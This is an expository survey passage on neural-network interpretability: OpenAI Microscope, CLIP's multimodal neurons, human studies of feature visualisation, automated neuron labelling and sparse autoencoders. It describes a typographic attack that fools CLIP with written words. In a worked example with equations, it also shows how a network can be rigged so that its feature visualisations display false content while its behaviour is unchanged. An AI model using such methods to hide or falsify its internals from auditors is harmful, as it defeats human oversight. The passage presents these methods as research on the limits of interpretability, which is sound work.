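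The most serious limit for a reference work is that positions on the map have no lasting meaning. Water may be at the bottom left in one layer and at the top right in the next, and there is no way to link the two views. Carter and colleagues say that it is hard to learn anything by comparing atlases of two slightly different models, which makes the method a poor guide for people who want to improve a model. Even for a single layer, a new layout can move everything, so "the cell near the top left" identifies a cell only within one published atlas. Later maps of sparse-autoencoder features partly avoid this problem, because each point is a numbered feature that keeps its number when the layout changes.

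## OpenAI Microscope and whether people can read its images, 2020 to 2023

After Activation Atlas, which showed combinations of neurons, OpenAI returned to individual neurons with its next public tool, Microscope. The website, launched in April 2020, held precomputed images for every significant layer and neuron of a few well-known vision networks. According to InfoQ (2020), it offered feature visualisations, the dataset images that activate a neuron most, and plots of the neuron's responses to families of artificial images. OpenAI's announcement gives the number of networks as eight at the top and nine further down. InfoQ counted eight, while VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* counted nine and put the collection at millions of images.

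### An address for every neuron

Every neuron in Microscope had its own link. To show why this is useful, OpenAI gives the example of one researcher telling another that neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 is a car detector, built from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). Anyone who doubts this can open the three pages and check it within a minute. If the top pictures for 4b:373 mostly show dinner plates rather than wheels, that is evidence against the claim.

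The link also identifies which network the claim is about, which could otherwise be unclear, since OpenAI mentions five versions of InceptionV1 in circulation.

The pages are less help with the words "built from", which concern the weights connecting the two earlier neurons to the later one. Pictures of what each neuron responds to don't show those weights. *200 COP in MI*, a guide to open problems for people new to interpretability, recommends Microscope. It also lists the Weight Explorer, a separate tool for looking at the weights, but calls it "somewhat janky". Even a large weight doesn't show how much the car detector depends on wheels. To find out, a researcher would have to switch off 4b:373 and run the network on pictures of cars.

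OpenAI's main argument for the site was speed. Lucid, the software library that made the images, was already free to use, but running it for one neuron took minutes, and covering a whole network could take hundreds of hours on specialised processors. With the images already made, looking up a neuron took seconds. The developers say this quick feedback was essential to discovering some unexpected features. They are describing their own tool, but they name a well-documented case.

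### High-low frequency detectors

A picture has high spatial frequency where its brightness changes over short distances, as in fur or wire mesh, and low spatial frequency where it changes slowly, as in a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a, an early layer of InceptionV1, that respond when one side of an image patch has high spatial frequency and the other side has low. Nobody had been looking for these neurons, whereas researchers expected to find curve detectors because biologists had already found them in animals.

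The feature visualisations for these neurons all had a busy side and a smooth side, and the contrast remained in a deliberately varied set of images for one neuron. The top-activating photographs showed the same contrast. For neuron 136, they included the mesh of a microphone and the head feathers of a hummingbird. The neuron also responded to the text of a watermark, where the frequency changes but no object ends, so a reader who saw only the microphone and the hummingbird could wrongly conclude that it detects the edges of objects.

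Microscope supplies the kind of evidence described so far. Schubert and colleagues then made their own test images, with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They rotated the images step by step and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the ranges covered the full circle.

The team also examined the weights and found that the neurons in the preceding layer with the strongest connections to the detectors fell into two groups, which were the same for all the detectors. To check what the neurons in each group had in common, the team showed the network images that each contained a single frequency. One group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of orientation. A detector for a given orientation has positive weights from the low-frequency group on one side of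 its patch and negative weights on the other, with the signs reversed for the high-frequency group. This arrangement explains how the detector works, and the team could easily have found a different one.

The detectors seem to help the next layer find where objects end. Of the 20 neurons in that layer with the strongest weights from the detectors, eight take part in some form of boundary detection. The team also found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet, all between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the network. This gives some support to the claim in *Zoom In* that different models learn analogous features.

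The weakest part of the account is its explanation of how the network uses the detectors. Schubert and colleagues based it on weights and did not switch the detectors off to see whether the boundary detectors would work less well. But the evidence identifying the detectors themselves is about as strong as any in work on single neurons, and most of it came after the browsing.

### From a Spider-Man neuron to an attack with pen and paper

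In early 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied its neurons in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. Readers can follow the work from the first observation to the test through the paper's list of who did what.

Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov found the first striking neuron while looking through top-activating examples. It responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Goh and colleagues call such neurons multimodal because they respond to one theme in photographs, drawings and writing. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had been the first to notice that the network was learning to read. When the team realised that CLIP was using text to classify pictures, he suggested trying to fool it with written words. Chelsea Voss tested this attack and confirmed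 that it worked.

In one example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the word "iPod" appears eight times across a photograph of a meerkat. CLIP gives "iPod" a probability of 95.5 percent and "meerkat" 0.2 percent. OpenAI also got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by exploiting neuron 1330, which responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Handwriting in a real photograph often makes CLIP misclassify the image too.

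The tests show that writing in a picture can change the answer, but not that CLIP mistakes the meerkat for an iPod. The classifier has to divide its probability among a fixed list of names, and the picture contains both a meerkat and the word "iPod". The role of neuron 1330 is less certain than the effect on the output, since dollar signs may also act through other neurons. Repeating the test with neuron 1330 switched off would help to separate its effect from theirs. The idea came partly from Radford's observation about the behaviour of the whole model, not only from browsing.

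The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that the researchers used Microscope for this work. When the article came out, OpenAI added every neuron of one CLIP model to the public site, so outsiders could look at neuron 1330 and the rest. Among the others, OpenAI lists a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Finding such associations before a system goes into use may be the most practical use of a neuron catalogue, although a neuron's page doesn't show how often the association will affect a decision.

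The same study showed a limit of such catalogues. The team noticed that CLIP could often tell whether a personal photo had been taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but they could not find a San Francisco neuron. The city also didn't seem to break down neatly into neurons for "California" and "city". They suspected that CLIP stored the information as a direction across many neurons, or as something more complicated. Finding no neuron page for San Francisco therefore didn't mean that CLIP couldn't recognise the city.

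### Picking the right photograph

Microscope's pages are based on the assumption that people can learn something about a neuron by looking at its images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this for neurons in the middle of a network in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They believe they were the first to do so.

Their participants saw reference images for one neuron of InceptionV1, which were feature visualisations in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others. In the main version, nine of these images activated the neuron strongly and nine activated it minimally. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one from each extreme. Participants had to pick the one that activated the neuron strongly, so guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

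In the first experiment, with ten people, participants were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. They were also more confident and almost four seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. The team had included the photographs as a simple baseline and did not expect them to help more than the synthetic images.

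In a second experiment with the same arrangement, 23 people scored 72 percent with synthetic images and 91 percent with photographs. The score for synthetic images was ten points lower than in the first experiment, a reminder of how small these groups were, but the gap between the two kinds of image widened. When people saw one reference image instead of eighteen, as in many publications, the scores were 64 and 73 percent. Experts in this kind of network did no better than lay people. Scores for neurons that researchers had singled out as easy to interpret were only slightly higher than for random ones, and the difference was not significant, which is evidence against the suspicion that published examples are unusually readable.

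A fair objection is that photographs had an advantage because the test pictures were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answer that the purpose is to explain how the network treats natural pictures, which is also what most visitors to a neuron's page want to know. But the experiment measures prediction only on photographs, so synthetic images may still be better for some other purpose, such as comparing two networks.

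### Covering part of the picture

One such purpose was supposed to be finding what causes a neuron to activate, because a synthetic image can separate features that appear together in photographs, such as a dog's eyes and its face.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task to test this advantage. They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. One copy had the square where it reduced the activation most, and the other had it where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to say which copy activated the neuron more. The study included 323 crowd workers and two of the authors as experts.

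Crowd workers were right 60 percent of the time without reference images, 67 percent with feature visualisations, and 66 to 67 percent with photographs or a mixture of photographs and visualisations. The two experts did only slightly better. A rule that ignores the neuron and always chooses the copy whose main object is uncovered is right 63 percent of the time.

The images helped a little, and the kind of image made no measurable difference. This doesn't repeat the earlier finding that photographs are better, but it is in one way worse for feature visualisation, because the synthetic images should have had an advantage here. The task was hard, and a square of fixed size can't always cover exactly the part that matters. These problems probably lowered all the scores, but they wouldn't explain why the supposedly causal images helped no more than ordinary ones.

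### Nine networks and slightly harder questions

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and newer networks might have been easier to read. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the photograph-picking task for 767 neurons from nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, and about 76,000 passed their quality checks.

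Participants scored around 80 percent for every network when the reference images were photographs, and none of the newer networks did better than InceptionV1. Feature visualisations were less helpful than photographs for all seven networks compared. The comparison left out the two vision transformers, a newer design, because there was no generally accepted way to make feature visualisations for them. Feature visualisations worked better for a ResNet trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs than for the ordinary version, as some researchers had predicted, but still not as well as photographs.

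A small change to the questions produced the more important result for anyone who reads neuron pages. The test photographs had previously come from the very ends of the activation range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues took them from slightly further in, at the 99th percentile, where a picture still activates the neuron more strongly than 99% of pictures do. Scores with photographs fell sharply, and scores with synthetic images fell nearly to chance. The neurons that had been easiest to read were not reliably easy in this version of the test.

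The question would be unfair if the harder pictures activated the neuron for a different reason. The team checked the distribution of activations and found one smooth peak, without a separate bump for the strongest pictures. This is evidence against a different reason but doesn't rule it out, because two kinds of picture can produce activations that merge into one smooth curve. In the work on CLIP, Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images and found that a neuron's behaviour sometimes changes distinctly between medium and strong activations. Whether or not the reason differs, the page shows readers the neuron's extreme activations, although most of its activity is less extreme.

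A database could measure how readable each of its pages is. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that running their task on all of the roughly 7,000 neurons in InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. That is affordable for one old network but not for the millions of features in later databases, so the researchers published their data to help others develop automatic measures.

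### How to fake a feature visualisation

People may also misread an image because someone has tampered with the network. In *Don't trust your eyes*, described above, Geirhos and colleagues made a network's visualisations show whatever they liked, while the network lost almost no accuracy. Their method is simple enough to work through by hand.

Suppose a neuron F responds to feathers and a neuron D to doughnuts. The forger wants a neuron A that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. He adds a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for the kind of image that occurs during feature visualisation. This is an easy distinction, because visualisation starts from noise and never arrives at anything like a photograph. Two further neurons, B and C, then act as gates:

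B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a number larger than any activation, say 100. For a photograph of a feather, with F = 8, D = 1 and E = 1, B is max(0, 1 − 100), which is 0, and C is 8. A therefore outputs 8, the same as F. During feature visualisation E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The optimisation can then raise A only by making the image look more like a doughnut.

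A second method needs no classifier, because feature visualisation usually drives a neuron to activations far above anything a photograph produces. Geirhos and colleagues gave each neuron in one layer of a ResNet-50 an extra term that is zero for every natural image and dominates only at extreme activations. All 512 neurons in the layer then had nearly the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy did not change.

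Forgery might concern a regulator auditing a company's model, but few people who open a neuron page need to worry about it. A broader concern is how much a function's largest value can reveal about the rest of it. Geirhos and colleagues treat a neuron as a function f of the image and suppose that a reader knows exactly which images produce its highest and lowest activations. A reader who always guesses that the neuron's activation is midway between these two values is never off by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no other way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because another function with the same extremes always exists that behaves differently in between.

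The proof about guarantees covers only the worst case. Trained networks may not behave that badly, and Borowski's participants did far better than chance. But the experiment with slightly harder photographs points in the same direction as the proof, and it used ordinary networks that nobody had tampered with.

### What remains of the case for the images

Users of feature visualisation had partly answered their critics in advance. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah and his co-authors, said that the method would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and later articles from the same circle advised combining it with other evidence. Microscope did this by showing dataset examples next to the synthetic images. The work on high-low frequency detectors used a much wider range of evidence, so its findings would have stood even if one kind of image had proved unreliable.

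Schubert and colleagues also argue, more directly, that every change to a pixel in a feature visualisation is there because it made the neuron respond more strongly, a causal link that photographs lack. This argument is sound for the synthetic image, but the occlusion study found that people could not use this causal information to make better predictions about photographs. Combining the two kinds of image did not help in that study either.

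Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations for exploring but not for confirming, which most defenders of the method could probably accept. They also note that using photographs instead does not fully solve the problem, since Nanfack and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone with access to a network can manipulate its top-activating examples as well.

### A link is not an archive

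As quoted by The Next Web (2020), Microscope's pages described the site's primary value as "providing persistent, shared artifacts" for long-term comparison of models. OpenAI planned to add more models and techniques within months, and the CLIP neurons followed in March 2021. *200 COP in MI* later referred to "the old OpenAI interpretability team". In August 2026, OpenAI's announcement still linked to Microscope, but the link does not show whether the site works.

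The uncertainty matters less for Microscope than it would for many databases. "InceptionV1 4c:447" still identifies a neuron as long as somebody keeps the right version of the network, and Lucid can make new images for it. The new images may not match the old ones, because the optimisation starts from random noise. Remaking the whole collection would again take hundreds of processor hours. To recover the top-activating photographs, a researcher also needs the same dataset. An article that gives only a link to a neuron's page loses its evidence if the host closes the site. Schubert and colleagues printed the images in their article and named each neuron by layer and number, so a reader with a copy of the network can still check them.

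## Language-model neurons and automatic labels, 2021 to 2024

A page for a language-model neuron shows text where Microscope showed pictures. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron outputs one activation per token, so a viewer can display a passage and highlight the tokens on which the neuron is active. Top-activating examples carried over to text easily. Feature visualisation did not, because it relies on making small changes to the input, which is possible with pixels but not with words.

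Neuroscope, a website by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, has a page for every neuron in a range of language models. Each page shows the 20 passages that activate the neuron most. One of Nanda's examples, neuron 456 in a small one-layer model, activates on "the" after "love" in what seem to be comments on arts and crafts blogs. Nanda suggests that beginners browse the pages until they notice a pattern, then test the neuron on new text to refine their guess.

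Collecting the passages takes little computing. *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons* describes running 4 million pieces of text through Llama-3-8B, a model with 458,752 neurons, and keeping 32 passages for each neuron. This took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Working out what the passages have in common takes longer, and the answer can depend on the texts searched.

### One neuron, three meanings

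In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a Google language model that represents each sentence as a vector of 768 activations in its last layer. The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 depended on which collection of text they searched. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date, and in novels, they were about characters taking something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Anyone who had searched only one collection would have seen a clear pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion about the neuron.

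To find out how common this is, the team had two annotators judge each set of ten sentences without telling them how the set was chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, but in only 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. However, the patterns changed with the dataset, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

Annotators found patterns in 82 percent of the sentence sets for random directions, about as often as for neurons. Bau and colleagues had found far fewer concept detectors in an image network after rotating its neurons, but the two results may not conflict, because the methods differed. Bau and colleagues compared activations with labelled regions across a whole dataset, while the annotators read only ten sentences per set. The top pictures for a random direction in the image network had also looked meaningful.

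Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. Suppose each sentence is a point on a plane, and a neuron's activation is the point's horizontal position. The Quora questions are all near the top, and those furthest to the right happen to be about songs. The Wikipedia sentences are all near the bottom, and those furthest to the right happen to begin with dates. Searching either dataset for the sentences that most activate the neuron therefore returns a list with a clear theme, although higher activation means neither "song" nor "date".

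The lists are coherent because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten most extreme points in a dataset are often neighbours. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, with one finding an average of 1.6 patterns per set and another finding 0.56.

Some meanings did hold across datasets. The team counted how often common words occur at different levels of each neuron's activation. Within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation for 23 to 30 percent of neuron–word pairs. It did so in all four datasets for 1.9 percent of pairs, far more than chance would produce.

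The team recommends testing an interpretation on several datasets. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), the researchers took the weaker precaution of searching one mixed collection, the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets. The top passages for the neurons in their examples came from at least two of these datasets. The researchers accept that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest activations in only one kind of text, because that text would then fill the list of top passages.

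### A label, a simulation and a score

Reading ten passages for each of several hundred thousand neurons is too much work for people. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead and applied their method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller OpenAI model.

*Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes how the team labeled neurons and scored the labels. The team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and took the 20 that activated a neuron most. GPT-4, the explainer, received these texts with the activations and wrote a short label. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, received the label and a text without the activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

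Suppose the label is "musical instruments" and the text is "She played violin softly":

| Token | Real activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 |
| played | 0 | 1 |
| violin | 8 | 9 |
| softly | 2 | 0 |

If x stands for the real activations and y for the simulated ones, with averages x̄ and ȳ, the correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).

Both averages are 2.5. The numerator is 47 and the two sums of squares are 43 and 57, so r = 47/√2451, or about 0.95.

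The label scores this well even though the simulator predicted no activation for "softly". If the simulator had predicted 0, 0, 8 and 0, the score would rise to 0.97, but the label would still account for only one of the two tokens that activate the neuron. Correlation gives most weight to the largest activations. The choice of texts adds to this effect. The main scores came from a mix of top-activating and random texts, and the top-activating texts contain far more strong activations than ordinary text does.

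The team also had a stricter test, ablation scoring, which measures whether the simulated activations could replace the real ones inside the model. The researchers substitute the simulated activations for the neuron's own and measure how much the model's predictions for the next token change. They then substitute the neuron's average activation everywhere and measure the change again:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the average)

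If the first change is 0.02 and the second 0.05, the score is 0.6. A label that is no better than the average gets 0. Ablation scoring took a lot of compute, so the team mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

### Mostly low scores

In its announcement of the same title, OpenAI acknowledged that the results were poor. Over 1,000 neurons, well under 1 percent of the total, had a label that scored at least 0.8, and most of these neurons were not very interesting. The vast majority of labels scored badly, and a later project at the research organisation Transluce reported an average score of 0.151. The team also found that scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger models.

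A low score doesn't show whether the problem is due to the explainer, the simulator or the neuron. GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did, so some neurons could probably have been labelled better. OpenAI also points out that a polysemantic neuron may have no accurate short label, so the team used an optimisation procedure to search for directions that were easier to label than neurons. Atkinson and Feucht report that the directions it found in layer 10 scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The procedure maximised this score, so a higher average was expected, and the increase doesn't show that GPT-2 XL uses these directions.

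The team published all the labels with a browser for viewing them. A copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists what the data include for each neuron: the top passages, passages from several lower levels of activation, a random sample, and the neurons in other layers with the strongest connections to it. Someone who distrusts a label can therefore check it against weaker activations. (Neuronpedia's first version, a game in which people labelled neurons, drew on this collection.)

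Researchers found some of the more interesting neurons by browsing. In their list of contributions, Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with being the first to notice that the labels were too broad. Dan Mossing found other neurons, including some for similes, by comparing the labels with a simple table of each neuron's average activation for each token. If such a table predicts a neuron's activations well, the neuron probably responds to particular words regardless of context.

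The data also contained an error, which the team announced in August 2023. The team had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of one mathematical function from the original. The effect was small. In GPT-2 Small, half the activations were off by less than 0.01, and one in a thousand by more than 0.17. But the team had used the wrong values to produce both the labels and their scores, and any copy of the data made before the announcement contained them.

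### Testing the best labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested only high-scoring labels. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8.

They read each label as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the label covers and nothing else. To test the first half, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit the label, then checked whether the neuron activated on them. To test the second half, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the label. They checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95 percent valid.

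Even among the best labels, precision (the share of words fitting the label that activated the neuron) was 0.64, and recall (the share of activating words that fitted the label) was 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" in the test sentences, and one labeled "color-related words" did not activate on "magenta".

Huang and colleagues explain how such labels could have scored 0.8 with the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". The original scoring used five top-activating texts and five random ones. None of the top five will contain only "2001", so the mistake can show up only in the random five. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent. The other 99.5 percent of the time, the label can get a perfect score even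 though its precision is only 0.5.

The test is harsh in that it counts any activation above zero, however weak, so a label that correctly describes a neuron's strong activations can still have low recall. OpenAI had claimed only that labels scoring above 0.8 account for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. The zero threshold doesn't explain the low precision, though, because those errors are words that fit the label but don't activate the neuron at all.

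In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues changed activations inside the model. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, then giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The team tried such swaps on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and places, such as naming the capital of a country. They used the labels to choose which neurons to swap and compared the results with those from swapping random neurons.

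Choosing neurons by label worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where it did somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the concept worked much better than either. The labels must therefore be partly at fault, because they missed better candidates in the layers. Even the better method needed hundreds of neurons to have most of its effect, and the team found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough. This is a problem for any atlas with one page per neuron, even if its labels are good.

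Huang and colleagues also object to the labels' ambiguous wording. More than 30 percent of the labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether pasta counts. Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", doesn't make clear whether the neuron should activate on a question mark. They suggest that a programming language might express such claims better. A short program would be easier to test but harder to search for and slower to read. They accept that the labels can be useful for exploring hypotheses, which is how most visitors to a neuron's page use them.

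### Labels as yes-or-no predictions

By 2024 researchers were labelling millions of sparse autoencoder features, and scoring the labels by simulation had become too expensive. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) at the research group EleutherAI developed cheaper scoring methods. Because a typical feature is inactive on almost all text, they first test whether its label can be used to distinguish passages that activate it from those that don't, and put less weight on predicting the exact activation.

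In detection, a language model reads the label and a passage and decides whether the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it reads passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. If the label for Nanda's neuron 456 were "the word 'the'", it would score well in fuzzing, because the marks would be on "the", but badly in detection, because nearly every passage contains that word. A label with a high fuzzing score and a low detection score probably names the right words but leaves out the context in which they activate the feature.

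Surprisal scoring measures how much more a label helps a language model predict activating passages than other passages. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the label and the passages into vectors, then checks whether the label's vector is closer to those of the activating passages than to those of the others. Paulo and colleagues compared the methods' scores with people's ratings of 81 labels. The costs in the table are for 100 passages per feature, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model for every method except embedding.

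| Method | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Surprisal | not given | 0.34 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing scores agreed with human judgments more closely than simulation scores did, at a fifth of the cost or less. The comparison is small, and people may share some of the scoring model's mistakes, but it gives little reason to pay for simulation. The team recommends using several scoring methods where possible. Writing the labels costs even less than scoring them, at about $200 for a million features.

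Cheaper tests made it practical to check labels against weak activations. Paulo and colleagues drew equal numbers of test passages from ten activation levels and found that labels written from only the top examples were less accurate at the lower levels. These labels were short and specific, and good at ruling out passages that don't activate the feature, but they missed many that do. Labels written from examples at all levels covered more, but some were so broad that they meant little.

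Scores vary widely among the paper's sample labels. "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95 in detection and 0.88 in fuzzing. A label beginning "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts" scored 0.68 and 0.56, where guessing would give about 0.5. The two labels look equally reliable in a database that omits their scores.

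These tests also depend on the passages that don't activate the feature. In an earlier blog post, EleutherAI calls randomly chosen counterexamples a weak test of precision. For example, a random passage about football won't reveal that a feature labelled "legal documents" responds only to patents. EleutherAI suggests taking counterexamples from neighbouring features, which respond to similar text. It also suggests having a model write new examples from the label and counting how many activate the feature, though these examples may lack variety. For a label about the word "stop", the model might write only sentences with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop".

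### Scoring a feature's effect on the output

None of these scores measures a feature's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it, and its detection score was 0.6. When they strengthened the feature, the model produced words related to reputation.

To label such features, they introduced intervention scoring. The model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with a change to the feature. A second model then reads both continuations, and the score is

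S = average of [log p(label | changed text) − log p(label | normal text)],

where p is the probability the second model gives to the label. If the label is "words about reputation" and is ten times as probable after the changed text, that pair contributes log 10, or about 2.3. A strong enough change could make the model repeat a single word, which would be easy to label and would reveal little. The team therefore compares features only when the changes shift the model's predictions by the same amount.

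Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A feature with a poor label may therefore be easy to describe by its effects, but a visitor who filters a database by the usual scores would not see it.

### Training models to write labels

Transluce returned to neurons, but used specially trained models instead of general-purpose ones. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each neuron got two labels because its activations can be positive or negative. One neuron's positive examples include "Eastern" and "east coast", and its negative examples are about places in the Pacific Northwest.

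Their explainer writes 25 candidate labels for each set of examples. A simulator, a language model the team trained for this task, scores the candidates, and the best one goes into the database. In one example from an earlier version of the explainer, five candidates for the same neuron scored between 0.01 and 0.86. One rejected label was "mentions of stability, reliability", which sounds plausible because one of the activating words was "stable". The highest-scoring label was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". The team then trained the explainer on top-scoring labels so that it would write better ones.

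The whole database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. A human expert labelled 100 neurons at 3.6 minutes each, and at that speed labelling every neuron in the model once would take about 27,500 hours. The automatic labels scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55, although the expert could see the scores and revise the labels.

These figures are much higher than the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL, but the scoring had also changed. Choi and colleagues used 20 top-activating texts for every 5 random ones, and they had trained their simulator on labels much like those it scored. When they rescored the same labels using a simulator without this training, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic labels and 0.34 for the expert's. The automatic labels still scored higher, but the scores depend heavily on the simulator. A score on a neuron's page therefore means little unless the page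 also gives the scoring method.

Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator could learn connections between labels and activations that people don't see, and so give higher scores to labels that are less clear to people. They also found neurons with labels about the Bible that activate on texts with no biblical content. Their database mainly covers top activations, but some of the model behaviour they wanted to explain depended on weaker ones.

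### Label quality since 2025

Later work has had the same problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), labels for features of a multilingual model had median scores of 0.75 in detection and 0.76 in fuzzing. More specific features tended to score higher. But recall was lower than precision, because the labels described the one or two languages in a feature's top examples and omitted others that activated it more weakly.

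*Beyond Top Activations* (2025), co-written by Tsui-Wei Weng of the University of California, San Diego, also criticises the human tests, describing existing crowdsourced evaluations as noisy, costly and mostly limited to the highest activations. Participants may therefore approve a label without seeing the cases where it fails. The paper proposes using a model to choose the most informative inputs for people to judge, including inputs with lower activations. It appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026.

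Other researchers have changed the information used to write labels. One labelling method on Neuronpedia shows the language model 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. This might produce a useful label for a feature like the one for reputation, even if its activating passages have nothing obvious in common. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) starts from the weights instead. A description based on the weights alone would avoid the problem of neuron 221, because weights don't change with the dataset, but someone would still have to check how the feature behaves on real text.

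## Sparse-autoencoder feature browsers, 2023 to 2024

Some neurons have no single meaning, so a better label does not help. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic describe a small language model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They published pages for learned features instead.

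The researchers had first tried to train models whose neurons would be readable from the start. Superposition requires several neurons to be active together, so they trained models in which only one neuron activates at a time. This removed the superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

Training can favour a neuron with two meanings over a neuron with one. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and reads four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. The training loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability among three tokens the rest of the time, so the loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability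 between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. The team concluded that it was better to leave the model unchanged and decompose its activations after training.

### Rebuilding a vector from a few features

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a sparse code, a list of feature activations that are nearly all zero. The decoder uses this code to rebuild the vector. The activation of feature i is

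f_i = max(0, e_i · (x − b) + c_i),

and the rebuilt vector is

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m.

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, e_i holds the weights that detect it, and b and c_i are constants. Training sets all of these by lowering the loss

L = average of [ |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m) ].

The first term is the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second term penalizes activations, and researchers choose the number λ to set the strength of the penalty. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

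Take a layer with two neurons and a list of three features: legal text, with direction (0.8, 0.6), French, with direction (−0.6, 0.8), and recipes, with direction (0, −1). A word in a French contract produces the activation vector (2.8, 4.6). With λ = 1 and b = 0, three possible codes for it compare as follows:

| Legal text | French | Recipes | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | Sum of activations | Loss |
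|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | (2.8, 4.6) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 5.6 | 2.8 | 1 | (2.8, 4.6) | 0 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 | (2.7, 3.9) | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |

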